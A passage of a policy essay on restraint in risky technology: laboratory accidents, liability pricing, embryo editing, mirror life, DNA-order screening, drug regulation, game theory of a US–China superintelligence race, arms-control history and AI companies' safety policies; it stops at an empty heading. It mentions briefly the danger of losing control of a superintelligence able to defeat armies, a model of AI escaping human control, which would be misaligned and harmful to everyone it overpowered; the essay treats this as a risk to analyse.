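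Nobody knows how often such accidents happen. *Laboratory-acquired infections and pathogen escapes worldwide between 2000 and 2021* (Blacksell et al., 2023) identified published reports of 309 infected people, eight of whom died, and 16 pathogen escapes. The true numbers are certainly higher, since many laboratories never publish their accidents. American laboratories that handle listed dangerous pathogens report roughly 200 possible releases or exposures a year, most of which infect nobody. The United States has no comparable reporting system for all its other laboratories.

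The White House claims that laboratory incidents likely caused both COVID-19 and the 1977 Russian flu. The 1977 virus closely resembled strains from around 1950, so it probably came from a stored sample, but it may have spread through a vaccine trial rather than a laboratory escape. US intelligence agencies disagree about the origin of COVID-19, and in 2025 an advisory group to the World Health Organization (WHO) said that China hadn't provided the data needed to settle the question.

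Laboratories have a reason to hide accidents, because reporting one invites criticism and staying silent usually has no consequences. The number of reported accidents is therefore a poor guide to safety, since a rise may mean that people are becoming more honest.

### Putting a price on risky research

Farquhar and his colleagues suggest adding an experiment's expected harm to its cost. Grant reviewers already know how to compare uncertain scientific benefits with a price, so nobody would have to put a number on the benefits.

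Suppose a laboratory has a 1 in 100,000 chance of causing a pandemic that would do $1 trillion of damage, so the expected harm is $10 million. The laboratory could buy better equipment for $500,000, which would make the accident ten times less likely, or it could study the question without live virus, which is more expensive but carries no such risk. The table shows the costs in millions of dollars.

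| Option | Direct cost | Expected harm | Full cost | Cost if liability stops at $10 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary laboratory | 1 | 10 | 11 | 1.1 |
| Safer laboratory | 1.5 | 1 | 2.5 | 1.51 |
| Study without live virus | 2 | 0 | 2 | 2 |

A funder who considers only direct costs will choose the ordinary laboratory. A funder who must pay the full cost will use live virus only if doing so is worth an extra $500,000, and in that case will choose the safer laboratory.

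Farquhar and his colleagues propose two ways to set the price. The first is to make laboratories liable even for accidents that weren't their fault and require them to buy insurance. Insurers lose money if they misjudge the risk, so they have a reason to estimate it carefully. But no insurer could pay for a global pandemic, so the law might need to cap liability. With a cap of $10 billion, the ordinary laboratory again looks cheapest, as the last column shows.

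The second way is for the government to commission an estimate of the risk and charge laboratories accordingly. This doesn't require a willing insurer, and the charge can cover the danger that a terrorist might use a published result, which courts would find almost impossible to handle. But the estimate would be open to political pressure.

Experts also disagree greatly about the size of the risk. Lipsitch and Inglesby (2014), in *Moratorium on Research Intended to Create Novel Potential Pandemic Pathogens*, put the chance of a pandemic at between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 1,000 for each year a laboratory does such work. Ron Fouchier, who led the Dutch experiments, replied in *Studies on Influenza Virus Transmission between Ferrets* (2015) that it was less than 1 in 33 billion. For a $1 trillion pandemic, the annual charge would be as much as $1 billion on the first estimate and less than about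 $30 on the second. The method works well only if someone can narrow this range.

Premiums that rise after an accident would also encourage laboratories to hide their mistakes. Farquhar and his colleagues suggest forbidding such increases, although insurers would then have to ignore useful evidence. Insurance may also do little to discourage risky research. *A python's embrace?*, a study of clinical trial insurance, reports that many people who study trials doubt that insurance makes academic researchers avoid risky ones.

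### Edited babies

In November 2018 the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced the birth of twin girls whose embryos he had altered with CRISPR, a gene-editing tool. This was germline editing, which means the girls could pass the changes on to their children. He Jiankui stood to become famous for doing it first. The girls and any descendants bear the risk of unintended mutations, though none of them could consent.

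A Chinese court sentenced He Jiankui, whose project produced the first gene-edited babies, a pair of twins, to three years in prison. China later made implanting an edited embryo a crime. Starting a pregnancy with an edited embryo is also illegal in the United States, where Congress bars the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) from even considering proposals for trials. The only other publicly confirmed birth is a third child from the same project.

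In May 2025, three gene-therapy organisations, one of which represents companies, called for a ten-year global moratorium on heritable human genome editing (Alliance for Regenerative Medicine, *Leading Gene and Cell Therapy Organizations Call for a 10-year Moratorium*, 2025). They repeated the call that November in response to commercial efforts (ISCT, *Global Scientific Consortium Reaffirms Position on Human Heritable Genome Editing*, 2025). Most gene-therapy companies treat patients without altering the genes those patients pass on, but a scandal over edited babies could damage the whole field, just as an accident at one nuclear plant can harm the owners of all the others.

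Start-ups have different incentives. Gene therapies often cost millions of dollars per patient, but Lucas Harrington, who later co-founded the embryo-editing company Preventive, estimated in 2024 that editing an embryo could cost as little as a few thousand. Undark's *The Push for Artificial Inheritance* reports this estimate and the concern that companies might move to countries with laxer laws. Preventive raised almost $30 million in 2025 from investors including Sam Altman of OpenAI. Two other start-ups, Bootstrap Bio and Manhattan Genomics, have closed without announcing a scientific breakthrough, one for lack of money and the other because its founders fell out, according to 凤凰网's *胚胎基因编辑商业化未止步* (2026), a Chinese article that relays a *Financial Times* report.

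One of Manhattan's founders, Cathy Tie, now runs Origin Genomics in New York. She said in NPR's *This startup wants to prove gene-editing embryos is safe* (2026) that she hopes to gather enough data to persuade Congress to lift its ban. People like Nicole Ezra, who has invested in Origin with her husband, might benefit. Ezra carries a mutation that causes bowel cancer and had most of her large intestine removed at 13. Couples like the Ezras can already use IVF to choose an embryo without the mutation, but after several rounds they got one healthy embryo, and the pregnancy ended in a miscarriage.

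The law has held for eight years, but nobody yet has a safe product to sell. Most couples with a genetic disease can also choose an unaffected embryo, which limits demand for editing. The law will be tested if editing starts to work well, or if companies can credibly offer parents taller or cleverer children. Citizens of a country that forbids its regulator to look at the evidence might then travel to clinics that nobody inspects.

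### Mirror life

Many of the molecules in living things come in left-handed and right-handed forms, and life on Earth uses mostly one form of each. A mirror bacterium would use the opposite forms throughout. Immune systems recognise germs partly by the shape of their molecules, so they might miss a mirror bacterium. The viruses and predators that keep ordinary bacteria in check might miss it too. In December 2024, 38 scientists from nine countries warned in *Science* that such a bacterium could cause lethal infections in people, animals and plants. They concluded that nobody should make one unless compelling evidence shows it would be safe.

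Some of these scientists had wanted to build mirror cells themselves (JCVI's *Researchers call for global discussion about possible risks from “mirror bacteria”*, 2024). Several had shared a $3 million grant from the US National Science Foundation in 2019 to design and build them (Asimov Press' *The Dangers of Mirrored Life*). One of them, Kate Adamala, said she could list the steps needed to build one (Scientific American's *Creating ‘Mirror Life’ Could Be Disastrous, Scientists Warn*).

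Scientists had discussed the danger of mirror cells informally for decades, but according to WHO's *Questions and answers on mirror biology and mirror life* (2026), nobody had assessed it thoroughly. The people who knew most about mirror cells were being paid to build them. Funding from outside the field helped change that. According to Ornes's *No one's sure if synthetic mirror life will kill us all*, the charity Open Philanthropy began paying Kevin Esvelt of MIT in 2019 to study biological dangers, including mirror cells.

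Institutions have responded quickly to the prospect of mirror life. The Straits Times' *Mirror life and why we should avoid creating it* lists a warning from a United Nations scientific board in March 2026 and a call for a global moratorium from UNESCO's bioethics committee. The US funding ban of July 2026 also covers mirror organisms. These responses came while scientists still thought mirror life was at least a decade away, so they are an exception to Collingridge's rule that nobody can foresee the need for control while control is easy. Mirror life may arrive sooner than that, because laboratories are getting better at building cells from parts and advanced AI might speed up this work.

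The scientists had little to lose by stopping. The WHO sees few benefits in mirror life beyond satisfying curiosity, and chemists can make useful mirror molecules without it. Those molecules resist breakdown in the body, and at least one drug made almost entirely from mirror-image building blocks is already on the market. Deciding which steps towards a mirror cell to forbid is harder, because some of them would also lead to better medicines. Some scientists would forbid making a mirror version of the ribosome, the machine that cells use to build proteins. No binding international ban exists, and funding rules don't apply to private laboratories. The danger is also partly an extrapolation, because nobody can confirm it without making the organism.

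### Who checks DNA orders?

Many biologists order DNA from companies that make it to their specifications. A careful company compares each order with a list of dangerous sequences and checks who the customer is. Staff have to investigate every flagged order, and customers dislike the delay. A company that skips the checks can charge less and deliver sooner, while the public bears the risk.

Several companies agreed to screen their orders anyway, and in 2009 they founded the International Gene Synthesis Consortium. People often estimate that its members make up about 80% of the market. But a malicious customer needs only one careless supplier, so screening 80% of orders could remove much less than 80% of the danger. Screening also puts companies at a disadvantage against competitors that don't screen, and some of the companies that do have asked for a law requiring every supplier to screen.

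In 2024, the US government tried to reward careful DNA suppliers by telling researchers with federal grants to buy only from companies that screened their orders. In May 2025, Trump ordered officials to revise or replace this framework within 90 days, and they missed the deadline. Even if they restore it, suppliers could still sell unscreened DNA to customers without federal funding.

Customers and regulators also can't easily see how well a company screens. In 2024, Esvelt's group reported that 36 of 38 companies, some of them consortium members, had sent it pieces of the 1918 influenza virus, which killed tens of millions of people. A law would therefore need to require regular tests, or companies could comply with cheap screening that misses dangerous orders.

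### When regulators are too slow

A drug regulator can approve a harmful drug or hold back a good one. The victims of a harmful drug can sue and testify before Congress, while the families of patients who die waiting may never learn that a drug could have saved them. Officials therefore have a reason to ask for another study.

Around 1960, the sedative thalidomide caused severe birth defects in about 10,000 babies worldwide. Frances Kelsey, a reviewer at the FDA, had kept it off the American market by demanding more data, and President Kennedy gave her a medal. In 1962 Congress required companies to prove that new drugs were effective as well as safe. The economist Sam Peltzman (1973) found in *An Evaluation of Consumer Protection Legislation* that the number of new drugs fell by more than half after the law, and concluded that patients lost more than they gained. Critics replied that the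 decline had started before the law and that many of the missing drugs might have been useless.

Human insulin, the first medicine made with recombinant DNA, was submitted to the FDA in 1982. Henry Miller, who led the review, later wrote that his team was ready to approve it after four months, when reviews usually took more than two years. His supervisor agreed that the evidence was good but worried about how a quick approval would look if anything went wrong. Miller waited until the supervisor went on holiday and got the approval signed by someone more senior. This is only Miller's account, but it fits a regulator's incentive to avoid blame for approving a drug that later causes harm.

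The FDA sped up after people began to blame it for delay. AIDS activists, many of them dying, surrounded its headquarters in 1988. In 1992 Congress let the agency charge drug companies fees to hire more reviewers, in return for meeting deadlines. *Cost-benefit analysis of the FDA* (Philipson, Berndt and colleagues, 2008) estimated that the faster reviews saved 140,000 to 310,000 years of life, while drugs later withdrawn as unsafe took away at most 56,000, which means the old pace had been too slow.

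The deadlines may also have caused some harm. *Drug-Review Deadlines and Safety Problems* (Carpenter, Zucker and Avorn, 2008) found that drugs approved just before a deadline were more likely to be withdrawn later or to need serious warnings. The FDA disputed the paper's data. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's new 18-month limit could carry the same risk.

How cautious a regulator should be depends on the disease. A common standard of evidence allows at most a 2.5% chance that a useless drug will pass its trial. Isakov, Lo and Montazerhodjat (2019), in *Is the FDA Too Conservative or Too Aggressive?*, weighed the harm of approving useless drugs against the harm of rejecting good ones. For pancreatic cancer, which kills most patients quickly and has few treatments, they found that the limit should be about 24% to 28%. For prostate cancer, which is usually less deadly, they found that it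 should be 1.2% to 1.5%, which would make the common standard slightly too lax for that disease.

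## Can rivals agree to slow down, and have they done so?

A national regulator can make every company it oversees slow down at once, but no regulator has authority over both the United States and China. Each will therefore hold back from building superintelligence only if it thinks this is in its own interest. Many people think an agreement between them is hopeless because the race is a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side gains by defecting whatever the other does. Others think it is a stag hunt, in which both sides would hold back if they trusted each other to do so.

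### Which game is it?

An August 2026 essay, *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, shows that whether rivals can agree to slow down depends on how dangerous the technology is. Suppose two countries each decide whether to build superintelligence. A country scores W if it wins and −W if it loses, and both score −D if there is a disaster. The first country to build superintelligence causes a disaster with probability p and otherwise wins. If both countries build, each has an even chance of finishing first. If neither builds, both score 0.

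A country that builds alone expects to score (1 − p)W − pD. This is better than mutual restraint only if

(1 − p)W > pD, which means p < W/(W + D).

A country always does better by building if its rival builds, since it then has some chance of winning. The race is therefore a prisoner's dilemma when p is below W/(W + D) and a stag hunt when p is above it. If a disaster is nine times as bad as winning is good, this threshold is 10%. The table shows what a country can expect on either side of the threshold when W = 10 and D = 90.

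| What happens | 5% risk of disaster | 20% risk of disaster |
|---|---|---|
| Neither country builds | 0 | 0 |
| It builds alone | 5 | −10 |
| Both build | −4.5 | −18 |
| Only its rival builds | −14 | −26 |

If the risk is 5%, a country that trusts its rival to hold back does best by cheating. At 20%, it has no reason to cheat, but it will still build if it expects its rival to build.

*The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* responds to Hunter Ash, a critic of AI safety proposals, who claimed that restraint makes sense only if the risk of disaster is well above 50%. He is right if a disaster is only as bad as winning is good. If it is 99 times as bad, restraint makes sense once the risk exceeds 1%. People disagree about this ratio more than the essay acknowledges. One comment on it points out that a leader might expect victory to bring an almost endless life, as Bostrom's argument suggests,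 and so value winning about as much as he fears doom.

Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), in *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, reach a similar result for countries that will build AGI regardless and choose only whether to go carefully or fast. Suppose coming first is worth 100, coming second is worth 20, and going fast against a careful rival raises a country's chance of coming first from 50% to 75%. Going fast is then worth an extra 20. If it also creates an expected loss of 15 for each country, the game is a prisoner's dilemma. If the expected loss is 30, both countries prefer to be careful together, so the game is not a prisoner's dilemma, despite the paper's title. In both cases, a country that expects its rival to go fast will do the same, because it faces the shared danger anyway.

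Supporters of racing usually assume that superintelligence would let its owner overpower any other military. In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) accept this assumption and argue that it makes racing a bad idea. A country that saw its rival approaching such a weapon might attack first. Losing control of an AI able to defeat a superpower's army would also be terrible. Even if the winners kept control of it, the few people in charge could use it to overthrow their own government. In the essay's game, Katzke and Futerman are arguing that p and D are larger, and W smaller, than supporters of racing admit.

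Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, also doubt that the winner would gain so much, because rivals could steal its models, copy its methods or sabotage its data centres. In one of their payoff tables, a country scores 3 if it races alone or if neither races, 1 if both race, and 0 if only its rival races. They conclude that racing is no longer the dominant strategy. But a country in this table never does worse by racing, and it does better if its rival races, so any doubt about the rival's restraint is a reason to race. They argue more convincingly that rivals react to each other, since no country is certain to race whatever happens, and one that starts racing gives the other a reason to follow.

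### How much trust is enough?

In a stag hunt, holding back can be a country's better choice even if it isn't sure that its rival will do the same. In the essay's game, restraint is better if the chance that the rival also holds back is at least (1 − p)W/(pD). With the table's numbers, that threshold is 11% if the risk of disaster is 50%, 44% if the risk is 20%, and 81% if the risk is 12%, just above the crossover.

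Katzke and Futerman similarly argue that verification does not have to be close to perfect. In their example, mutual restraint is worth 10 to each country, racing alone is worth 2, racing together is worth 1 and holding back alone is worth 0. A country should then hold back if it thinks there is at least a 1 in 9 chance that its rival will. The threshold is this low because they make mutual restraint five times as valuable as racing alone. Leaders who thought the two were nearly equal in value would demand much better evidence that their rival would hold back.

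In the essay's game, the worse it is to lose, the more confident a country must be that its rival will hold back before it agrees to do the same. If losing is five times as bad as winning is good, the confidence required rises from 44% to 71%. A government that dreads living under its rival's AI might therefore refuse an agreement that it would like to see work. Making defeat worse doesn't turn the stag hunt into a prisoner's dilemma, however, because that depends on how a country ranks building alone against mutual restraint, and it loses to its rival in neither case.

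Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, expects any agreement to collapse. He wrote in 2024 that "breakout" is too easy in a tight race, since a country that resumed work could gain a decisive advantage before anyone stopped it. With a 20% risk, neither country in the table would want to resume work, even if nobody were watching. But if safety researchers reduced the risk to 5%, each country would gain by cheating, so the agreement might end because the research it made time for had succeeded. The race that followed would be less dangerous than the one they had avoided, though both countries would still prefer that neither raced.

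The countries might also disagree about the risk. Suppose the United States puts it at 20% and China at 5%, or the other way round. The more optimistic country wants to build regardless of what its rival does. The more worried country can see this, so it builds too, although it expects to lose 18 by doing so. Abraham and colleagues list differing perceptions among the things their model leaves out, and this may be the most important of them. Persuading one government that superintelligence is dangerous achieves little unless the other also believes it.

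The two countries may not be equally advanced either. In *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026) find that countries are most likely to race when they are nearly level. If one is well ahead, it may be frightened enough to pause while the other keeps going, because the pause is the weaker country's only chance to catch up. Two of the paper's seven authors work at the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a ban on superintelligence, but this result complicates the case for a ban. It also complicates Aschenbrenner's proposal that the United States build a lead and then use part of it for safety.

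In a stag hunt, verification only has to reassure each country that the other is holding back, but in a prisoner's dilemma it has to expose cheating soon enough for others to catch up or retaliate. In the version of Abraham and colleagues' model where the race lasts many years, countries hold back partly to protect what they earn from ordinary AI in the meantime. The threat of losing those earnings is weaker when AGI might arrive next year, because a country that cheats would have little left to lose.

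Inspections thorough enough to reassure a rival can also reveal secrets that help it plan an attack. The political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman, whose work Katzke and Futerman draw on, think this is the main reason arms control is rare. Katzke and Futerman think a superintelligence project would be fairly easy to check because it would need enormous data centres, separate from most civilian work. This is less convincing if companies reach superintelligence by improving the products they already sell, since satellite photographs of a data centre don't show what its chips are computing.

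### The bomb

In the essay's simplest example, building nuclear weapons is a prisoner's dilemma. A country loses 1 by building them and can take 2 from a rival that has none, so it is better off building them whether or not the rival does. The first attempt to prevent a nuclear arms race failed in much the way this example predicts.

In June 1946, when only the United States had atomic bombs, the financier Bernard Baruch presented an American plan to the United Nations. An international authority would control every dangerous nuclear activity, from uranium mines to reactors, and inspect countries for secret work. No country could veto the punishment of a violator. Once the controls were working, the United States would give up its bombs. The Soviet Union wanted countries to destroy their bombs first and settle the details of inspection later.

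Baruch's plan required the Soviet Union to open its territory and stop its own project while the United States still had the bomb. The Soviet plan required the United States to disarm and trust a closed country not to build one. Neither country would accept even a short period of weakness. Stalin had also ordered a crash programme the year before, so he might have rejected any version of Baruch's plan. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb in August 1949.

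A decade later the United States was racing against Soviet missiles that mostly didn't exist. Many officials and politicians believed the Soviet Union was about to deploy hundreds of missiles that could reach America, creating a "missile gap". The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, encouraged this belief by boasting that his factories turned out missiles like sausages. The US Air Force, which wanted more missiles, gave some of the highest estimates, and John F. Kennedy campaigned on the gap in 1960. In September 1961, after studying satellite photographs, American intelligence agencies cut their estimate to between 10 and 25 launchers. Historians now put the number at about four.

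The correction came too late to prevent the arms race. Kennedy's government then ordered a force that reached 1,000 Minuteman missiles, and the Soviet Union later built a comparable one. The people who supplied the estimates had gained from making the threat look large, and nobody could check their figures until the satellites flew.

Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, fear that the United States is repeating this mistake with China. They see little public sign that China is trying to reach superintelligence first, and note that technology companies do much of the lobbying about a Chinese threat. The US government has repeatedly loosened its limits on selling advanced chips to China, which would be strange in an all-out race. A false belief that a race is under way can start one, though public evidence can't rule out a secret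 Chinese programme.

### Limits that held for a while

Nuclear rivals eventually agreed on some limits. The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union stopped testing in 1958 without a treaty. The Soviet Union resumed in September 1961 and soon exploded the largest bomb in history. Two years later the three countries signed a treaty that banned tests in the air, under water and in space.

Fallout from these tests was reaching everyone's food, including in the countries doing the testing, so each government had its own reason to stop. Each could also detect the others' tests without sending inspectors. Underground tests were harder to identify because they could be mistaken for earthquakes. The United States wanted at least seven inspections a year on Soviet soil and the Soviet Union offered at most three, so the treaty left out underground tests. The ban held because it reduced fallout while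 letting the arms race continue. Bomb designers moved their work underground, and the United States carried out roughly twice as many tests after the treaty as before it.

The Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 went further. Under the treaty, countries without nuclear weapons accept inspections and promise not to build any. In return, they get help with civilian nuclear power and a promise that the nuclear powers will work towards disarmament. Kennedy had warned in 1963 that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons by the 1970s, but only nine have them now.

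Security guarantees probably did more to prevent the spread of nuclear weapons than the promise of disarmament. West Germany and Japan could rely on American protection, and the United States pressed South Korea and Taiwan, which depended on its support, to abandon their weapons programmes. India, Pakistan and Israel never joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty, and North Korea left in 2003. All four felt threatened by a powerful enemy and did not trust an ally to protect them.

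The United States and the Soviet Union cooperated on the treaty during the Cold War because neither wanted more countries to have the bomb. Rivals may find it easier to agree on stopping others than on limiting themselves. In *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, Root (2026) reaches a similar conclusion about AI. He begins with a prisoner's dilemma in which the United States and China sabotage each other, and finds that new weapons and the chance of a first strike make the dilemma worse. Cooperation to stop the technology from spreading becomes possible only when he adds the growing risk of misuse and accidents.

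The superpowers were slower to limit their own arsenals. Their first agreement on long-range missiles, in 1972, relied on satellites for verification and capped launchers but not warheads. Both sides therefore put several warheads on each missile, and the Soviet stockpile more than doubled by 1986. The world's total fell from about 70,000 nuclear warheads that year to about 12,200 in 2025.

Most of this fall came after relations improved in the late 1980s. The Soviet Union under Mikhail Gorbachev could no longer afford the competition, and it accepted inspections that earlier leaders had called spying. Under a 1987 treaty, which eliminated almost 2,700 missiles, American inspectors lived beside a Soviet missile factory and checked what left it. Both countries also had far more warheads than they needed to deter an attack, so they lost little by giving some up. The first superintelligence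 might be worth much more than those extra warheads, which would make it harder to give up.

These agreements have since broken down. The United States left the 1987 treaty in 2019, accusing Russia of building a forbidden missile and pointing out that the treaty did not restrict China. New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian long-range weapons, allowed each country 1,550 deployed warheads. Inspections stopped during the pandemic in 2020 and never resumed. Russia suspended its participation in 2023, during its war in Ukraine, and the treaty expired on February 5, 2026, with no replacement.

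China's arsenal nearly doubled between 2020 and 2025, to about 600 nuclear warheads, which made mutual limits less attractive to both the United States and Russia. American officials are reluctant to accept a limit that doesn't bind China, and China sees no reason to accept one while it has far fewer warheads than either country. An AI agreement between the United States and China could face the same problem if another country became a serious competitor.

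### A ban without inspectors

In November 1969 President Richard Nixon announced that the United States would give up biological weapons, without waiting for the Soviet Union to do the same. The United States had good reasons to stop even if its rival carried on. Nixon's advisers thought germs were unreliable on a battlefield, and the country could answer a biological attack with nuclear weapons. They also worried that American research would show poorer countries how to make a cheap weapon of mass destruction.

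This made a treaty easy to write. The Biological Weapons Convention, which opened for signature in 1972, bans countries from developing, making or keeping biological weapons. It has no inspectors. A country that suspects another of cheating can complain to the UN Security Council, where the accused country may have a veto.

The Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention and then expanded its biological weapons programme, which employed tens of thousands of people. Part of the work was done by Biopreparat, a network that posed as a civilian drug and vaccine business. In April 1979 anthrax leaked from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed bad meat. Western governments learned the scale of the programme only after Vladimir Pasechnik, one of its senior scientists, defected in 1989. President Boris Yeltsin admitted to the programme in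 1992.

Soviet leaders could easily cheat because a laboratory that makes vaccines looks much like one that makes weapons. Some of the scientists involved later said they had believed the American programme was continuing in secret. If their leaders believed this too, they were like the country in the stag hunt that expects its rival to build, and the convention gave them no way to find out that they were wrong.

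Governments spent years negotiating inspections for the Biological Weapons Convention, but the United States rejected the draft in 2001. It argued that inspections would miss determined cheats while exposing the secrets of drug companies and its own biological defence work. This is the problem that Coe and Vaynman describe. The convention still has no way to verify compliance. The US government says that Russia and North Korea have offensive programmes. Most other countries seem to comply, probably because they see little use for the weapons.

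A ban on superintelligence that relied on promises alone would be more likely to fail than the ban on biological weapons, because few generals wanted those weapons, whereas many governments and companies want the most capable AI.

### Saving the ozone layer

The treaty that protects the ozone layer has worked much better than the climate treaties Aschenbrenner points to in support of his pessimism. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), used in refrigerators and spray cans, would destroy the layer, which shields the Earth from ultraviolet light. Countries agreed in the Montreal Protocol of 1987 to cut CFC production, and later to ban it. Every member of the United Nations has joined, and the world has stopped making about 99% of the chemicals covered.

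It helped that the largest producer, the United States, would have gained by acting alone. In *Of Montreal and Kyoto* (2007), the law professor Cass Sunstein cites official estimates that the Montreal Protocol would cost the United States $21 billion and bring it benefits of about $3.6 trillion, mostly by preventing skin cancer. If no other country had taken part, the United States would still have gained benefits of about $1.4 trillion. Restraint was therefore its better choice whatever other countries did, unlike in a prisoner's dilemma or a stag hunt.

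Industry resisted at first. DuPont, the largest maker of CFCs, cut back its search for substitutes around 1980, when new rules seemed unlikely. In 1986 it said it could have substitutes ready in about five years if there was a market for them, and it supported an international limit. Such a limit would create that market and stop foreign competitors from selling cheap CFCs to DuPont's customers. Companies developed substitutes in earnest only because they expected a rule, and the substitutes made the rule affordable.

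Other countries had less to gain, so the negotiators gave them more reason to join. Members of the protocol may not trade in CFCs with countries outside it, so as more countries joined, staying out meant losing more suppliers and customers. From 1990, richer members also paid poorer ones to switch from CFCs. *Who's Driving?* (Young, 2025) proposes a similar arrangement for AI, in which developers would pool their models and anyone caught cheating would lose access within 72 hours. The penalty would work only if the shared models were worth more than what the cheater had built in secret.

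The ozone treaty has also survived cheating. In 2018 scientists reported that emissions of one banned chemical, CFC-11, had been rising for several years. Scientists used measurements from South Korea and Japan to trace much of the increase to eastern China. The Chinese authorities cracked down on illegal producers, and emissions soon fell again. The cheats were small factories saving money on insulation foam. They gained no power over anyone else before they were caught, so a slow response was good enough. With superintelligence, a cheat could win the race during a delay that long.

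### Valuable technologies that few people pursued

Some technologies have gone undeveloped even though no treaty banned them. Katja Grace, co-founder of the research group AI Impacts, collected examples in her essay *Let's think about slowing down AI* (2022) to test the common belief that somebody will inevitably build any technology that is valuable enough.

One of Grace's examples is a vaccine against strep A, a bacterium that kills about 500,000 people a year. American regulators blocked human trials from the 1970s to the 2000s, after an early vaccine appeared to have harmed children. Grace also lists human cloning, genetic modification of people, geoengineering and new recreational drugs. She says people pursued nuclear power and genetically modified food much more slowly than they could have.

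Different incentives held back each of these technologies. Drug companies had no reason to develop a strep vaccine they couldn't test. Scientists who cloned a person would risk prison in many countries and disgrace almost everywhere, and would have few customers. A government that sprayed particles into the upper atmosphere to cool the planet could expect its neighbours to blame it for droughts. In most of these cases nobody had to negotiate with a rival, because the people who might have gone ahead had enough to lose at home. Cloning is perhaps the best example for Grace's argument, since countries with very different governments all refrained without a binding global treaty.

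Grace's list is enough to refute the claim that people always build whatever is valuable. It can't show how often they refrain, because she looked for cases of restraint and didn't count the valuable technologies that people went ahead and built. It is also hard to know what an undeveloped technology would have been worth. Grace suggests that countries may have neglected biological and chemical weapons simply because they aren't very useful. Other technologies on the list were only delayed, or were stopped only in some places. Several European countries banned fracking, for example, while it made the United States the world's largest producer of oil and gas.

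None of the civilian technologies on her list was likely to give one country lasting power over the rest. Human cloning or a strep vaccine wouldn't help one country invade another. The atomic bomb is the closest comparison to superintelligence in this respect, and both superpowers built it as fast as they could.

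## What have AI companies done when safety and speed conflicted?

No country has yet had to decide whether to hold back superintelligence, but AI companies have had to choose between safety and speed on a smaller scale. Several have published policies on how they will choose. These policies are useful evidence of when a company would give up a safeguard, because it has little reason to exaggerate its willingness to do so.

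### Anthropic's pledge to pause

In September 2023 Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy, a set of conditional promises. If a model became able to help someone make a biological weapon, for example, Anthropic would have to adopt stricter safeguards. The original policy, as quoted by PC Gamer, "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if Anthropic's models improve faster than its safeguards.

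Anthropic dropped that promise in its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (February 2026). It now separates what it will do regardless of its rivals from the stricter safeguards it recommends for the whole industry, which it won't commit to adopting alone. It still promises to delay highly capable models in two situations. If it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon catch up, it will wait until it can make a strong argument that it has contained the risk of catastrophe, or until it no longer has a significant lead. If it has strong evidence that every competitor with a comparable model can make such an argument, it will wait until it can make one too.

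Neither promise applies in a close race against a careless rival, which is when a company is most tempted to skip precautions. In the model by Armstrong and colleagues, a leader whose rivals know its position takes only as many precautions as its lead allows.

Anthropic said that if it paused while others carried on, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and careful companies would lose their ability to do safety research. It gave up its promise to pause because it expected competition to make the promise hard to keep, though it said this situation hadn't yet arisen.

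Another reason Anthropic (2026) gave in its announcement was that its tests often couldn't show whether a model had crossed a danger threshold. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, but that didn't prove they were dangerous. Longer laboratory studies took so much time that more powerful models were available when they finished. Anthropic also said that some safeguards might be impossible for one company to build, citing a report by RAND, a research organisation, which found that nobody could yet secure a model against the top-priority operations of the most capable states.

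A company without rivals would face these problems too, but it could wait for better tests and better security without losing its place. Competitors can overtake a company that waits, which gives it a reason to drop a promise that a monopolist could have kept.

*Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a commentary on the policy change, reports that many close observers think Anthropic broke its commitments. Anthropic had always called the policy a living document and announced the change openly. But a promise to pause can reassure rivals only if the company can't rewrite it when keeping it becomes inconvenient. Anthropic has since revised the policy again, and *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in force since July, still has an appendix on competitors.

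The old promise changed what companies did while it was easy to keep, but Anthropic withdrew it before keeping it became difficult. Anthropic says it developed better filters for dangerous questions about biology to comply with the promise, and switched on the stricter safeguards in May 2025 at a reasonable cost. OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted similar policies within months of the first version.

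### OpenAI's clause about its rivals

In April 2025, OpenAI updated its safety policy, the Preparedness Framework, to say that if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, "we may adjust our requirements". Fortune (2025) reported that the clause drew criticism, but OpenAI attached conditions. It said it would first confirm that the danger had really changed and announce the adjustment publicly. It would also check that the adjustment didn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and keep its own safeguards stronger than the other developer's.

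If every AI company considers only the extra risk its own model adds, each can justify weak safeguards. The reasoning makes some sense for a single company, because when a dangerous tool is already available to everyone, withholding a similar one does little to protect the public. But suppose a careless company's model gives terrorists a 5% chance of carrying out an attack, and a second model with weak safeguards would raise that to 5.2%. The second company can call the increase small, and so can the third and the fourth. If the first company then fixes its model, the danger remains because of the others.

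The requirement to stay safer than the careless rival limits this decline, but being slightly safer than the worst company isn't hard. The requirement to announce any change is more useful, because outsiders would at least know that OpenAI had lowered its standards.

### Shorter tests and late reports

OpenAI launched its model GPT-4o on May 13, 2024, a day before Google's annual developer conference. The Wall Street Journal later reported that executives had wanted to launch ahead of Google, and that safety staff had nine days to test the model. An analysis after the launch reportedly found GPT-4o more persuasive than OpenAI's internal standards allowed, though OpenAI's published assessment rated it safe enough to release. OpenAI seems to have based its deadline on a rival's schedule, which is evidence of racing.

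OpenAI has reportedly shortened its safety reviews significantly since GPT-4, according to The Decoder. The Financial Times reported in April 2025 that some testers had only days to test new models, compared with six months for GPT-4. One tester said that some of GPT-4's dangerous abilities were discovered only after two months. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025 but did not publish the model's safety report until about three weeks later.

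A shorter test can be as good as a longer one if the company has automated it, as OpenAI has with some of its tests. A late report also doesn't mean the company tested late. But automation can't speed up a discovery that depends on people using a model for two months.

### The pauses of 2026

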